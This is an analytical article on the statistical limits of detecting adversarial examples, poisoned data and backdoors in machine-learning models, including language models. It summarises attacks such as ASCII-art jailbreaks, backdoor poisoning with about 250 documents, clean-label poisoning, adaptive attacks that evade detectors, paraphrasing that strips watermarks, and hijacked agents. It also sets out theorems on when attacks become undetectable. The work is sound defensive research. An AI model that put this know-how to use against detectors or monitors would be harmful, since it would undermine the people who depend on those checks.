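# Whether adversarial examples and poisoned data can be detected when they overlap statistically with clean data

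## The attacks, the detector's task and the claim that it cannot be done

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. An attacker can tamper with a machine-learning model at two stages. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until it gives good answers on a set of examples, called the training set. In deployment, people or other programs send the model new inputs and act on its outputs. Defenders want a detector, a rule that labels an item, a dataset or a whole model as clean or malicious, so that they can remove the malicious ones before they do damage. Whether a good detector can exist when malicious data look statistically like clean data is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one.

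A taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) contains much of the field's vocabulary and the claim examined here. NIST released it in March 2025 as voluntary guidance and plans to update it every year.

### Altered inputs

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered at the time of use, often slightly, so that a model gives a wrong or forbidden answer. In a well-known case described in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), researchers made a vision system fail to recognise road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, though a driver would still have recognised the signs.

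An attacker who has full access to the model usually finds such alterations by optimisation, searching for the change to the image, below some size limit, that pushes the model hardest towards the wrong answer. The attacker guides this search with the model's gradients, which measure how much its output shifts when each pixel shifts. Attackers without that access can send the model trial inputs and watch the answers, typically using fewer than 1,000 inputs with recent methods. They can also build the attack against a substitute model of their own, and it often works against the original model too.

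Chatbots have adversarial examples too. In one attack, the user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters, and the chatbot complies with a request it would refuse if the word were written in plain English. The two prompts mean the same thing but are far apart as strings of characters, so whether one is a "slightly altered" version of the other depends on how the alteration is measured. Real attackers also don't always use optimisation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake log-in pages) that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images.

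### Altered training data

Poisoned data are training data that an attacker has added or altered to change what the trained model does. In an early case from 2008, attackers wrote emails containing long runs of words common in ordinary mail. These emails entered a spam filter's training set labelled as spam, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam and started blocking legitimate messages.

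That sort of poisoning makes the model worse for everyone, so the owner will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to notice because it affects the model's behaviour only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that introduced the idea, the attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The model learns to associate the patch with that class. It can still work normally on images without the patch, so testing it on ordinary images reveals little about the backdoor.

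Backdoors do not need much poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents compromised the models to a similar degree at every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the training set. If a roughly fixed number of documents is enough, the poisoned share of a large training set can be tiny.

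In BadNets, the poisoned images have wrong labels, so a person checking the data could catch them. Clean-label poisoning removes that clue because every poisoned example has the correct label. This threat is realistic when the attacker supplies the data and someone else labels it. For example, anyone can submit a program file to a malware-analysis service, and antivirus tools then label it.

*Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024) uses a classifier of cats and dogs to explain how correctly labelled data can teach a model something false. The attacker wants the model to classify one particular photo of a dog as a cat. They take a small random set of cat pictures, change each by no more than a fixed amount ε, and keep the label "cat". They choose the changes by solving two nested problems. The inner one trains a model on the data with the altered cats included, and the outer one adjusts the alterations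 until that trained model classifies the chosen dog as a cat. The attack uses no trigger, and the model does as well as before on everything else.

The term comes from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), which describes an attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. When the victim retrained only the last layer of a network to tell dogs from fish, the attack succeeded every time. When the victim retrained all the layers, 50 poisoned images gave success rates of up to 60%. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu and colleagues (2019) considered an attacker who doesn't know the victim's network. They designed poison images to surround the target image in feature space, where a network represents images as numbers, and succeeded more than half the time while poisoning 1% of the training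 set. Backdoor attacks can also use clean labels, but they then typically need more poisoned samples.

A clean-label poisoned image has a correct label and looks normal, so a human checker would find nothing wrong with it. It still contains changes that the attacker computed, and a statistical test might detect these even when people cannot see them, so "clean-label" should not be taken to mean "indistinguishable from clean data".

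### What a detector decides, and how it errs

Some detectors judge a single item, either an input to a deployed model or one record in a training set. Others examine a whole dataset, where poisoned records may stand out as a group even when no single record does. One such method sorts the training data by the network's internal responses and looks for a separate cluster. A third kind of detector inspects the trained model. It may try to reconstruct a trigger that reliably produces one answer, or use a second model trained on thousands of examples to recognize backdoored networks.

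Any detector can flag a clean item or miss a malicious one. The false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. The true positive rate is the share of malicious items that it flags, and the rest go undetected. Most detectors compute a score for each item and flag everything above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean items. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold, and the area under it (AUC) is a common summary of how well the scores separate malicious items from clean ones.

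A detector's true positive rate and false positive rate mean little separately, because a detector that flags every input has a true positive rate of 100%. Even when both rates seem good, the detector can be useless if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, 100 of them malicious, and its detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 99 attacks but also flags about 10,000 clean inputs, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

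With poisoning, an attacker can also make up for filtered documents by submitting more. If 250 surviving documents are enough for a backdoor, and a filter removes 90% of the poison, the attacker has to submit about 2,500 documents, assuming the ones that get through work as well as the rest. That may be a nuisance, but it would hardly stop an attacker who can add documents easily.

A detector's true positive rate depends on the attacks used to test it, but in deployment the attacker chooses the attacks. The false positive rate doesn't have this problem because it depends on clean data, which no one alters to defeat the detector. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector is called an adaptive attack. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten published detectors they tested. Many failed even against an attacker who knew nothing about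 the detector. The rest relied on properties that their designers believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples, but an attacker who knew about those properties could avoid them. A later group circumvented 13 more defences, not all of them detectors, by designing an adaptive attack for each.

So a "reliable" detector must have a low false positive rate and a high true positive rate against the worst attack within the attacker's reach, including attacks designed to evade that detector. A high score against lazy attackers doesn't show how well the detector will perform once a determined attacker learns how it works. One can object that this standard is too demanding, since a detector that stops lazy attackers is worth having, and the people who cropped and blurred their phishing pages were not running adaptive attacks in the researchers' sense.

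### The claim in NIST's taxonomy

The claim takes up a few sentences in section 4.1.2 of the taxonomy, on the theoretical limits of robustness. Vassilev and colleagues write that it would be useful to know when a model is under attack, because the defender could respond before any harm occurs. But they say that building a detector for adversarial examples is "equivalent to robust classification", which they regard as hard in itself. Robust classification means giving the right answer on an input and on every altered version of it within some limit. They add that adversarial examples may come from the distribution the model was trained on or may be out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, so detecting OOD inputs is important too. For that task they cite "an impossibility result when there is an overlap" between in-distribution and OOD data.

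The argument that attacks are undetectable because they overlap with clean data combines two theorems, proved by different people about different problems.

The statement about equivalence comes from Tramèr (2021), *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, which shows how to turn a robust detector into a robust classifier, and the reverse. The conversion takes a great deal of computation and halves the size of the alterations that can be handled. Tramèr assumes that the attacker can move an input only a limited distance, but assumes nothing about whether altered and clean inputs overlap as distributions. His result does not prove that detection is impossible, since a good robust classifier, if someone found one, could be turned into a good detector, at least in principle.

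The statement about overlap comes from work whose extended version is Fang, Li and colleagues (2024). *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* proves that when the clean and out-of-distribution (OOD) distributions overlap and certain conditions hold, an algorithm trained only on clean data cannot be guaranteed to approach the best detector available to it. The paper's setting has no attacker, and its OOD data are inputs from classes absent from training, such as a picture of a horse shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. The taxonomy's glossary instead defines OOD data as data collected at another time and possibly under other conditions. A picture of a dog with a few altered pixels fits neither definition well, so applying the theorem to adversarial examples requires further argument.

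Neither theorem is about poisoned training data. The taxonomy mentions negative results on poisoning and backdoors in other sections, but those results depend on different assumptions.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), the taxonomy's lead author, lists the theorem of Fang and colleagues among several that "rely on strong assumptions" and may not apply in practice. He instead adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, without using distributions, and concludes that every set of guardrails (the rules and filters that decide which prompts a system accepts) will miss some adversarial prompt. NIST publicised the proof in June 2026 as a reason to give up on fixed defences and rely on constant searching for new attacks, continuous updates and quick recovery.

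That advice may well be sound, but the proof supports it less than the announcement suggests. In Vassilev's construction, no checker can verify that every program which outputs a given prompt is longer than some number n. That is separate from whether the prompt breaks the rules, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about the programs that print it. For example, a filter that refuses every prompt misses no attacks. A defender needs to know how many attacks get through at a tolerable false positive rate, and the theorem does not address error rates.

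### Four questions inside one word

People who say that malicious data are "indistinguishable" from clean data may have any of four questions in mind.

1. Can an item come from either source, so that the supports of the two distributions (the sets of items each can produce) have members in common?
2. How close are the two distributions, as measured by the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, their total variation distance?
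3. Can anyone learn a detector from clean data alone, without examples of the attack?
4. Can a test that tells the two apart be computed in feasible time?

Whether clean and malicious data overlap does not determine whether a detector can tell them apart. Take a sensor whose clean readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and whose malicious readings follow one centred on 10, both with a standard deviation of 1. Any reading could come from either source, yet a threshold at 5 gives the wrong verdict less than once in a million readings. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that a detector can be impossible to learn from clean data even when the supports of the two distributions do not overlap. In some cases from cryptography, computing time is the only obstacle. The output of a good pseudo-random generator differs from true randomness, and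 trying every possible seed would reveal the difference, but nobody has time to try them all.

The taxonomy's sentence about overlap concerns learning without examples of the attack when some items could come from either source, and it doesn't quantify the overlap. Under the definition Fang and colleagues use, two distributions overlap if both can produce items in any region, however improbable. The sensor's two bell curves easily meet that definition.

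## How the amount of overlap limits the best possible detector

Fang and colleagues treat overlap as either present or absent, but how well a detector can do depends on how much the two distributions overlap. Total variation distance measures this amount, and its definition leads almost immediately to a limit on every detector, regardless of design or computing power.

### Shared support and total variation distance

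Call the distribution of clean items P and the distribution of malicious items Q. For any set A of items, P(A) is the probability that a clean item belongs to A, and Q(A) is the probability that a malicious one does. Total variation distance is the largest gap between these two probabilities over all possible sets:

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Total variation distance (TV) is 0 if the clean and malicious distributions are identical, and 1 if some set contains all the malicious items and none of the clean ones. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on detecting AI-written text, gives an equivalent way to compute it. The overlap is the sum, over all possible items, of the smaller of each item's two probabilities, and TV is one minus the overlap.

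Suppose a detector computes a score for each item. Clean scores follow N(0,1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and malicious scores follow N(d,1), the same curve shifted right by d. Any score can come from either source, so the two supports are the same for every d. The curves cross at d/2, and the set whose probability differs most between the two distributions is all scores above that point. This gives TV = 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from N(0,1) falls below x. TV is about 0.38 for d = 1, about 0.87 for d = 3, and 0.9999994 for the sensor with readings centred on 0 and 10.

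Two distributions can also have different supports and still be nearly impossible to separate. Suppose one source draws a whole number at random from 1 to 1,000, and the other draws from 2 to 1,001. The numbers 1 and 1,001 identify their source with certainty, but a detector can only guess for the other 999 numbers, and TV is only 0.001.

### The limit for a single item

A detector flags some set A of items and passes the rest. Its true positive rate (TPR) is Q(A) and its false positive rate (FPR) is P(A). The difference between the two rates is therefore Q(A) − P(A), which by definition is at most TV:

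TPR ≤ FPR + TV

The limit also applies to a detector that classifies some items at random, because such a detector is an average of detectors that don't. The argument does not depend on the kind of data or how the detector was built.

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) applied this limit to telling human writing from language model output in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* The false positive rate and the miss rate always add up to at least 1 − TV. A detector that catches 90% of machine-written essays while wrongly flagging 1% of human ones is therefore possible only if TV is at least 0.89, which means an overlap of at most 11%. If both kinds of item are equally common, even the best detector misclassifies about 31% of items at d = 1 and 7% at d = 3.

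Flagging an item x adds P(x), its probability under clean data, to the false positive rate and Q(x), its probability under adversarial or poisoned data, to the true positive rate. The best detector for a given limit on the false positive rate therefore flags the items with the highest ratio Q(x)/P(x) first and continues until it reaches the limit. This is the likelihood-ratio test. Neyman and Pearson (1933) proved in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* that no other test with the same false positive rate catches more.

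In the bell-curve example, the ratio is e^(dx − d²/2), which rises with x, so the best test flags every score above a threshold. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1% and catches about 75% of malicious items at d = 3, but only about 9% at d = 1.

These figures are well below the inequality's upper limits of 88% and 39%. The likelihood-ratio test reaches the limit FPR + TV here only when the threshold is at the crossing point d/2, which gives a false positive rate of 6.7% at d = 3. TV alone doesn't determine the best detection rate at low false positive rates. If 38% of malicious items were of a kind that clean data never contain, and the other 62% were distributed exactly like clean ones, TV would again be 0.38, as it is for the bell curves at d = 1, but a detector could catch 38% of the attacks with no false positives.

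The same inequality limits the area under the ROC curve (AUROC, the measure that the previous section called AUC). The curve has to stay below the line TPR = FPR + TV, and it can't go above 1. The line cuts a triangle off the corner of the unit square, with two sides of length 1 − TV, so the remaining area is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. Multiplied out, this is the bound that Sadasivan and colleagues proved:

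AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

They also showed that for any distribution of human text, one can construct a machine distribution that reaches the bound exactly. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) wrote in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the likelihood-ratio test reaches the bound for every pair of distributions. That claim is too strong, because for the bell curves at d = 1 the best possible AUROC is 0.76, while the bound is 0.81.

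| Distance d | TV | Malicious items caught at 1% FPR | Limit from FPR + TV | Best AUROC | AUROC bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 9% | 39% | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 37% | 69% | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 75% | 88% | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0.9998 | 0.9999 |

All of this assumes that the defender knows both distributions. In the example the defender doesn't need to know d, because flagging high scores is the best test for every positive d. But if the attacker can shift scores in either direction, a detector that flags only high scores would miss nearly every item when the attack's scores are centred on −3. A detector that flags both high and low scores, with the same 1% of false positives, catches 66% of items at a distance of 3 instead of 75%. If the attacker can choose among many distributions, the relevant limit is the one for the distribution closest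 to the clean data, provided the attack still works there.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

As in the earlier example of a service with a million inputs a day, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If one input in 10,000 is malicious and the detector for d = 3 runs at a 1% false positive rate, under 1% of its alarms are correct. Axelsson concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is also the limiting factor in the performance of systems that look for break-ins on computer networks.

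If the defender wants half of the alarms to be correct at d = 3, they have to raise the threshold from 2.33 to about 4.25, and the detector then catches 11% of attacks instead of 75%. At d = 5, a detector that meets the same requirement catches 89%. TV is 0.87 at d = 3 and 0.99 at d = 5. When attacks are rare, small differences in TV near 1 therefore determine whether a detector is useful, and a summary like "87% separated" hides this.

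In recent tests of detectors for language models, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) also falls sharply as attacks become rarer. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. The better of two trained detectors would have a precision of 89% if one input in ten were an injection, 43% at one in 100, and 7% at one in 1,000. These figures imply that the detector flags injections about 75 times as often as ordinary inputs, which happens to be the ratio for the bell curves at d = 3 and a 1% false positive rate.

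"Clean" data can also include several kinds of item with very different false positive rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that look for language-model agents that have started to follow an attacker's instructions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but only 7.6% of its alerts were correct when 2% of runs were under attack, and only 0.4% when 0.1% were. It flagged 12% of ordinary runs and 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs chosen because they are difficult to tell from attacks. The share of its alerts that are correct therefore depends on how common hard negatives are in actual use. A simple detector based on word frequencies did better, with more than 50% of its alerts correct at the 2% attack rate.

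A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the example with d = 3, one input in 10,000 is malicious, but among flagged inputs the rate is about one in 134. This helps if a second check is impractical for a million inputs but practical for the 10,000 or so that the detector flags, though not if each alarm locks a customer out of an account.

### Several inputs from one source

The limit applies to everything the defender observes, which may be more than one input. Suppose nine inputs come from the same account and are either all clean or all malicious. The average of n scores has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so the distance between the clean and malicious averages, counted in standard deviations, is d√n. Nine inputs at d = 1 are therefore as easy to classify as one input at d = 3. Going from one input to nine at d = 1 raises TV from 0.38 to 0.87 and the detection rate at 1% false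 positives from 9% to 75%. With 25 inputs, the detection rate exceeds 99%.

As long as two distributions differ at all, the total variation distance (TV) between n independent draws from one and n from the other approaches 1 as n grows. Chakraborty and colleagues based their reply to Sadasivan and colleagues on this fact. They estimated that a detector needs on the order of 1/TV² draws, where TV is the distance for a single draw. That many is always enough, but some pairs of distributions need far fewer. For example, if the malicious source sometimes produces an item that the clean source never does, the defender only has to wait for one such item.

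The argument depends on having independent samples from the same source. Sadasivan and colleagues objected that the sentences of a document are correlated, and that a teacher can't realistically ask a student for a dozen more essays to confirm a result. Attackers can also deliberately violate the same-source assumption by mixing their inputs with clean ones.

### A few malicious records in a large dataset

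Poisoned training data usually have this mixed form. If a fraction g of the records is malicious, a randomly drawn record follows the distribution (1 − g)P + gQ. For any set A, the probability under this mixture differs from P(A) by g(Q(A) − P(A)), so the TV between the contaminated and clean distributions is g × TV(P, Q). With g = 0.1% and d = 1, it is 0.00038.

A defender can still detect the contamination if the dataset is big enough. The malicious records move the average score from 0 to g × d = 0.001. The defender needs nine million records, about 9,000 of them malicious, for this shift to equal three standard deviations of the average. That is the same separation that a single input has at d = 3. The best test, the likelihood-ratio test, needs about five million records. For small g, it is close to averaging e^(x − 1/2) over the records, which gives more weight to high scores.

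Either test requires knowing very precisely what clean data look like, and few real datasets are likely to be stable enough for that. If the average score of clean data shifts by a thousandth of a standard deviation, because of a new data supplier or a change in how people write, the test raises the same alarm as it would for an attack.

Even a correct alarm shows only that the set is contaminated, not which records are to blame. Klaus and Strimmer (2011), in *Signal Identification for Rare and Weak Features*, a paper about finding relevant genes, give the score at which a record is as likely to be malicious as clean:

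d/2 + (1/d) × ln((1 − g)/g)

For d = 1 and g = 0.1% this is about 7.4. Practically no record scores that high, even among nine million, so every record is more likely clean than malicious. The defender could still delete every record with a score above 2.33, but that would remove about 90,000 clean records along with about 830 of the 9,000 malicious ones.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied the same mixture of bell curves with rarer contamination, where there are fewer malicious records than the square root of the dataset's size. The average is no longer much help in this case. They describe a detection boundary, a value of d that depends on how rare the malicious records are. When d is above the boundary, the likelihood-ratio test separates clean from contaminated datasets almost perfectly as the datasets grow, and when d is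 below it, every test fails.

For a million records of which about 250 are malicious, the boundary lies near d = 1.7. To pick out most of the malicious records, a defender needs roughly d = 4.1, since by Klaus and Strimmer's formula that is where a typical malicious record becomes as likely malicious as clean. Between these values one can tell that something is wrong with the data but not find it. (Both figures come from results for very large datasets, so they are approximate.)

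The likelihood-ratio test requires the defender to know d and g in advance, which nobody does. Donoho and Jin proved that a method called higher criticism works everywhere the likelihood-ratio test does, without this knowledge. It counts the records above each possible threshold, compares that count with the number expected from clean data, and finds the largest excess relative to chance variation. When the malicious shift is fairly small, the best threshold is around 2d, which is higher than the malicious records' average. Few records of either kind lie that far out, but a much larger share of them are malicious. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extended the detection boundary to distributions other than bell curves.

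### Attackers who look at the data first

In the examples so far, the attacker picks a distribution and draws malicious items from it. An attacker who can see the clean data before changing them can hide much more easily. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples* (Smirnov, 2024) considers n independent scores from N(0,1). The attacker looks at the scores, then adds a or −a to some of them. The defender sees only the result and must decide whether an attack took place.

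Smirnov proves that everything depends on the share of scores that the attacker leaves untouched, and he gives the threshold as a function of the size of the shift:

G(a) = (4/π) × (e^(−π²/2a²) − (1/3)e^(−9π²/2a²) + …)

Suppose an attacker moves some of the n scores by d standard deviations each and leaves the rest untouched. Let G(d) be the untouched share at which detection becomes impossible. If the attacker has to leave less than G(d) untouched, some test detects the attack almost every time once n is large, but if the attacker may leave slightly more, no test does appreciably better than guessing. G(1) is about 0.01, G(2) about 0.37 and G(3) about 0.73. An attacker can therefore move about 99% of the scores by one standard deviation each, and no test will detect it appreciably better than guessing.

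The test behind the first half of this result divides the number line into bins of width a, with one bin centred on 0, and colours them alternately black and white. Adding or subtracting a moves a score into a neighbouring bin of the other colour. In clean data, the central bin's colour is slightly more common, and the two colours' shares differ by exactly G(a). An attacker who moves every score by a reverses that difference. Leaving a share G(a) of the scores unchanged, all in bins of the colour more common in clean data, is just enough to restore it.

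For the second half, Smirnov constructs a random rule that moves each score up, down or not at all, so that the new scores are still independent draws from N(0,1). The attacker gains almost nothing from knowing the defender's test, because the altered sample would pass any test that a clean one passes. Knowing the attacker's rule wouldn't help the defender either.

Smirnov also considers an attacker who has to move every score. To stay undetectable, this attacker must use a smaller shift as the sample grows. If the shift is a = c/√(ln n), where n is the sample size, the defender can detect the attack when c is above π but not when c is below π/√2. By the formulas in his proofs, the attacker can shift every score in a sample of a million by 0.5 and remain undetectable, but the defender can detect a shift of 1 with near certainty.

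If an attacker must instead choose the million shifts before seeing the scores, shifts of 0.5 up or down would raise the average squared score from 1 to 1.25, which is unmistakable in a sample of that size. Only shifts of about 0.03 or less would escape this check.

*Can we spot a fake?* (Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin, 2024) analyses a related game in which the attacker sees n scores drawn from a bell curve and adds any list of n numbers whose total size (the square root of the sum of squares) is at least r. The change is detectable when r exceeds about 2√n, twice the typical size of the data, because the altered sample is then too large to pass as clean. When r is around 2√n, the attacker can reverse the sign of every score, and the result looks just like clean data because the bell curve is symmetric.

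These results depend heavily on the shape of the data. The half of Mendelson and colleagues' theorem in which the defender wins extends to any distribution, but they extend the half in which the attacker wins only to data whose components are independent, symmetric and bounded. Neighbouring pixels and successive words are not independent. There also seems to be no simple general formula for the threshold. Mendelson and colleagues conjectured that a certain geometric measure of the attacker's options always gives it up to a constant factor, but Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, disproved this with a smooth version of Smirnov's coloured bins.

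### From "they overlap" to "they cannot be detected"

Shared support rules out only perfect detection. To show that a defender cannot detect an attack, one must show that TV is small, or at least too small given how often attacks occur and how many false alarms the defender can tolerate. Whether an attack counts as detectable therefore depends on the application. At d = 3, a detector can be right 93% of the time when half of all inputs are malicious. With the same two distributions, a detector can catch 11% of attacks when one input in 10,000 is malicious and half of the alarms have to be correct.

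A detector that works proves that TV is at least TPR − FPR, but one that fails is only weak evidence that TV is small, because a different detector might succeed. Sadasivan and colleagues tested a detector of watermarked text, in which a language model has favoured certain words to leave a statistical pattern. It caught 99.3% of the watermarked passages at a 1% false positive rate, so TV was at least 0.98. After another model had reworded the passages several times, it caught 9.7%. This shows that TV was then at least 0.09, but it could have been 0.1 or 0.9. Similarly, Carlini and Wagner showed that the ten detectors they bypassed were inadequate, but their work doesn't measure how close adversarial examples are to clean images.

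TV also depends on what the defender observes. A detector that combines nine independent features of an input, each with d = 1, could classify the input as well as one that uses a single feature with d = 3. Discarding information can reduce TV but never increase it. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated the TV between human text and the output of GPT-2 language models by sorting all the tokens into five groups and comparing sequences of groups, because comparing the full texts was not feasible. Their estimates fell as the models got larger, but estimates from such a coarse summary may be much lower than the TV between the full texts.

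How much clean and malicious data overlap depends on which features the defender measures. If the defender also records when an input arrived, who sent it and what they sent before, the two distributions change and may overlap less. The extra features stop helping if the attacker can imitate them too.

A feature can also separate one pair of populations but fail on another. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays, apparently because the wording was predictable. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the vocabulary, the rate fell to 12%, even though the essays then contained some AI writing. Another group built detectors for essays from one standardised test and reported near-perfect results, with no disadvantage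 for non-native speakers. Clean text has no single distribution, so a total variation distance measured for one kind of writing may not hold for another.

The attacker is also constrained, because malicious inputs must have some effect. Let B be the set of inputs that make a model give some forbidden output. A detector could flag exactly the inputs in B, and the limit would apply to it like any other detector. The attack's success rate is therefore at most TV plus the rate at which clean inputs cause the same output. If one clean input in 1,000 does so and the attack works 60% of the time, TV is at least 0.599. To reduce TV below that, the attacker must accept a lower success rate.

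This reasoning applies only when clean inputs rarely cause the effect. If an attacker makes a classifier label a picture of a cat "dog", the label itself is ordinary, and the defender would need some other way to establish that the picture shows a cat. A poisoned record is even harder to identify, because it does its damage through the model that someone later trains on it.

Smirnov's attacker only has to change the scores. If the altered scores are again an ordinary sample from N(0,1), a model that seldom misbehaves on ordinary samples will seldom misbehave on these, so the attack is pointless against it. But if the scores were measurements that people rely on, such as a company's daily gains and losses, reversing their signs would itself do harm.

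The attacker gave up very little in the rewording attack of Sadasivan and colleagues. Human raters found that 70% of the reworded passages preserved the content well, and 89% had good grammar and style. A spammer needs to keep the message but not the watermark. An attacker loses more by imitating clean data when the features that reveal the attack are also the ones that make it work.

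## Learning to detect attacks without having seen them

The limits in the previous section hold even for a defender who knows exactly how clean and malicious items are distributed. Most defenders have plenty of clean items but few or no examples of the attack they will face. The theorem on overlap by Fang and colleagues, which NIST's taxonomy cites, covers the extreme case, where a learner trained only on clean data has to flag items from an unknown distribution.

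### What "learnable" means

The learner receives n clean items, drawn independently, and then a stream in which a fraction g of the items is malicious. Both g and the malicious distribution are unknown. Fang and colleagues wrote their proofs with inputs from unseen classes in mind, but the proofs hold for any second distribution, including one an attacker chooses.

The learner must pick a detector from a fixed class, such as all neural networks of a given size. A detector's risk is the average cost of its mistakes. If every mistake costs 1, the risk is the share of items it gets wrong:

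risk = (1 − g) × false positive rate + g × miss rate

Let a case consist of a clean distribution, a malicious distribution and a share g. Detection is learnable for a family of cases if a single algorithm's risk exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most a bound that shrinks to zero as n grows. The same bound must hold for every case in the family. In the results on overlap, the family contains every share from 0 up to (but not including) 1 for each pair of distributions.

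A problem can be learnable even if every detector in the class has a high error rate. If the best one is wrong 30% of the time, an algorithm only needs an error rate that approaches 30% to meet the definition.

### Why the share of attacks matters

Suppose clean items are spread evenly over the numbers from 0 to 2, malicious items are spread evenly from 1 to 3, and a fraction g of all items are malicious. The detector should accept everything below 1 and flag everything above 2. Half of the clean items and half of the malicious ones fall between 1 and 2, where nothing distinguishes them. If the detector accepts items in this range, it misses half of the attacks, so its risk is g/2. If it flags them, it wrongly flags half of the clean items, so its risk is (1 − g)/2. When 1% of items are malicious, accepting gives a risk of 0.5% and flagging gives 49.5%. When 90% are malicious, accepting gives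 45% and flagging gives 5%.

Clean training data contain no information about g. With more of them, a learner could only estimate the range of clean items, 0 to 2, more precisely. Even a learner that knew the malicious distribution exactly would have to decide how to treat items in the middle stretch without knowing how common attacks are. If it flags a fraction q of those items, its risk is about q/2 above the best possible when attacks are very rare, and about (1 − q)/2 above it when nearly everything is malicious. The larger of these gaps is at least 25 percentage points, so no algorithm can guarantee a smaller gap for every g.

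The general argument is geometric. If one plots a detector's risk against g, the result is a straight line from its false positive rate at g = 0 to its miss rate at g = 1. The lowest risk in the class is the lower edge of all these lines together, and this edge may be bent. The learner's training data don't depend on g, so its expected risk is a straight line too. It can follow the lower edge for every g only if the edge is itself straight. Fang and colleagues call this requirement the linear condition:

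lowest risk at g = (1 − g) × lowest false positive rate + g × lowest miss rate

They show that the condition holds exactly when a single detector in the class can come arbitrarily close to both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest miss rate. In the example, a detector that flags nothing has a false positive rate of 0, and one that flags everything has a miss rate of 0, so the right-hand side is 0 for every g. The left-hand side is the smaller of g/2 and (1 − g)/2, which reaches 25% at g = 1/2, so the condition fails.

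Fang and colleagues prove that the linear condition always fails under two premises. The first is that at least one pair of distributions in the family overlaps, which means only that their total variation distance is below 1. The second is that the class contains a detector with no errors on clean data and another with no errors on malicious data, or detectors that come arbitrarily close. Every detector makes mistakes on one source or the other in the region of overlap, so the lowest risk is above zero for any g between 0 and 1. But the second premise makes the right-hand side of the condition zero, so the two sides can't be equal.

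The premise about error-free detectors is easy to satisfy in plain detection, because "flag nothing" and "flag everything" meet it. It is more restrictive when the system must also sort clean items into classes, because making no errors on clean data then requires sorting them all correctly, which is impossible if the clean classes overlap. Fang and colleagues conjecture that detection is learnable in some such cases even though clean and OOD data overlap. For plain detection with neural networks, or with a threshold on a network's score, they prove that any overlap between clean and OOD data makes the problem unlearnable.

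### How much the overlap theorem proves

The sensor's two bell curves in the first section overlap, so detection isn't learnable there if g is unknown, even though a threshold at 5 almost never errs. The theorem applies because the best threshold shifts slightly with g, so no fixed threshold is exactly the best for every value of g. Even with more data, the tiny gap between the learner's error and the lowest possible error doesn't shrink to zero.

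The theorem also allows a detector to do better than chance. In the interval example, a detector that flags half of the middle stretch at random is wrong 25% of the time for every g, compared with 50% for guessing on every item.

The defender may need only a rough idea of g. If they know that attacks make up less than half of the stream, accepting the middle stretch is the best choice whatever the exact value of g. Most services can probably assume this much. But that isn't enough if missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, because the defender should then flag the middle stretch as soon as g exceeds about one in 1,001. Few people know the rate of attacks on their system that precisely.

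Defenders can also avoid the issue by capping the false positive rate instead of minimising the total cost. With a cap of 1%, the best detector in the example flags everything above 2 and a fiftieth of the middle stretch. It catches 51% of the attacks, however common they are.

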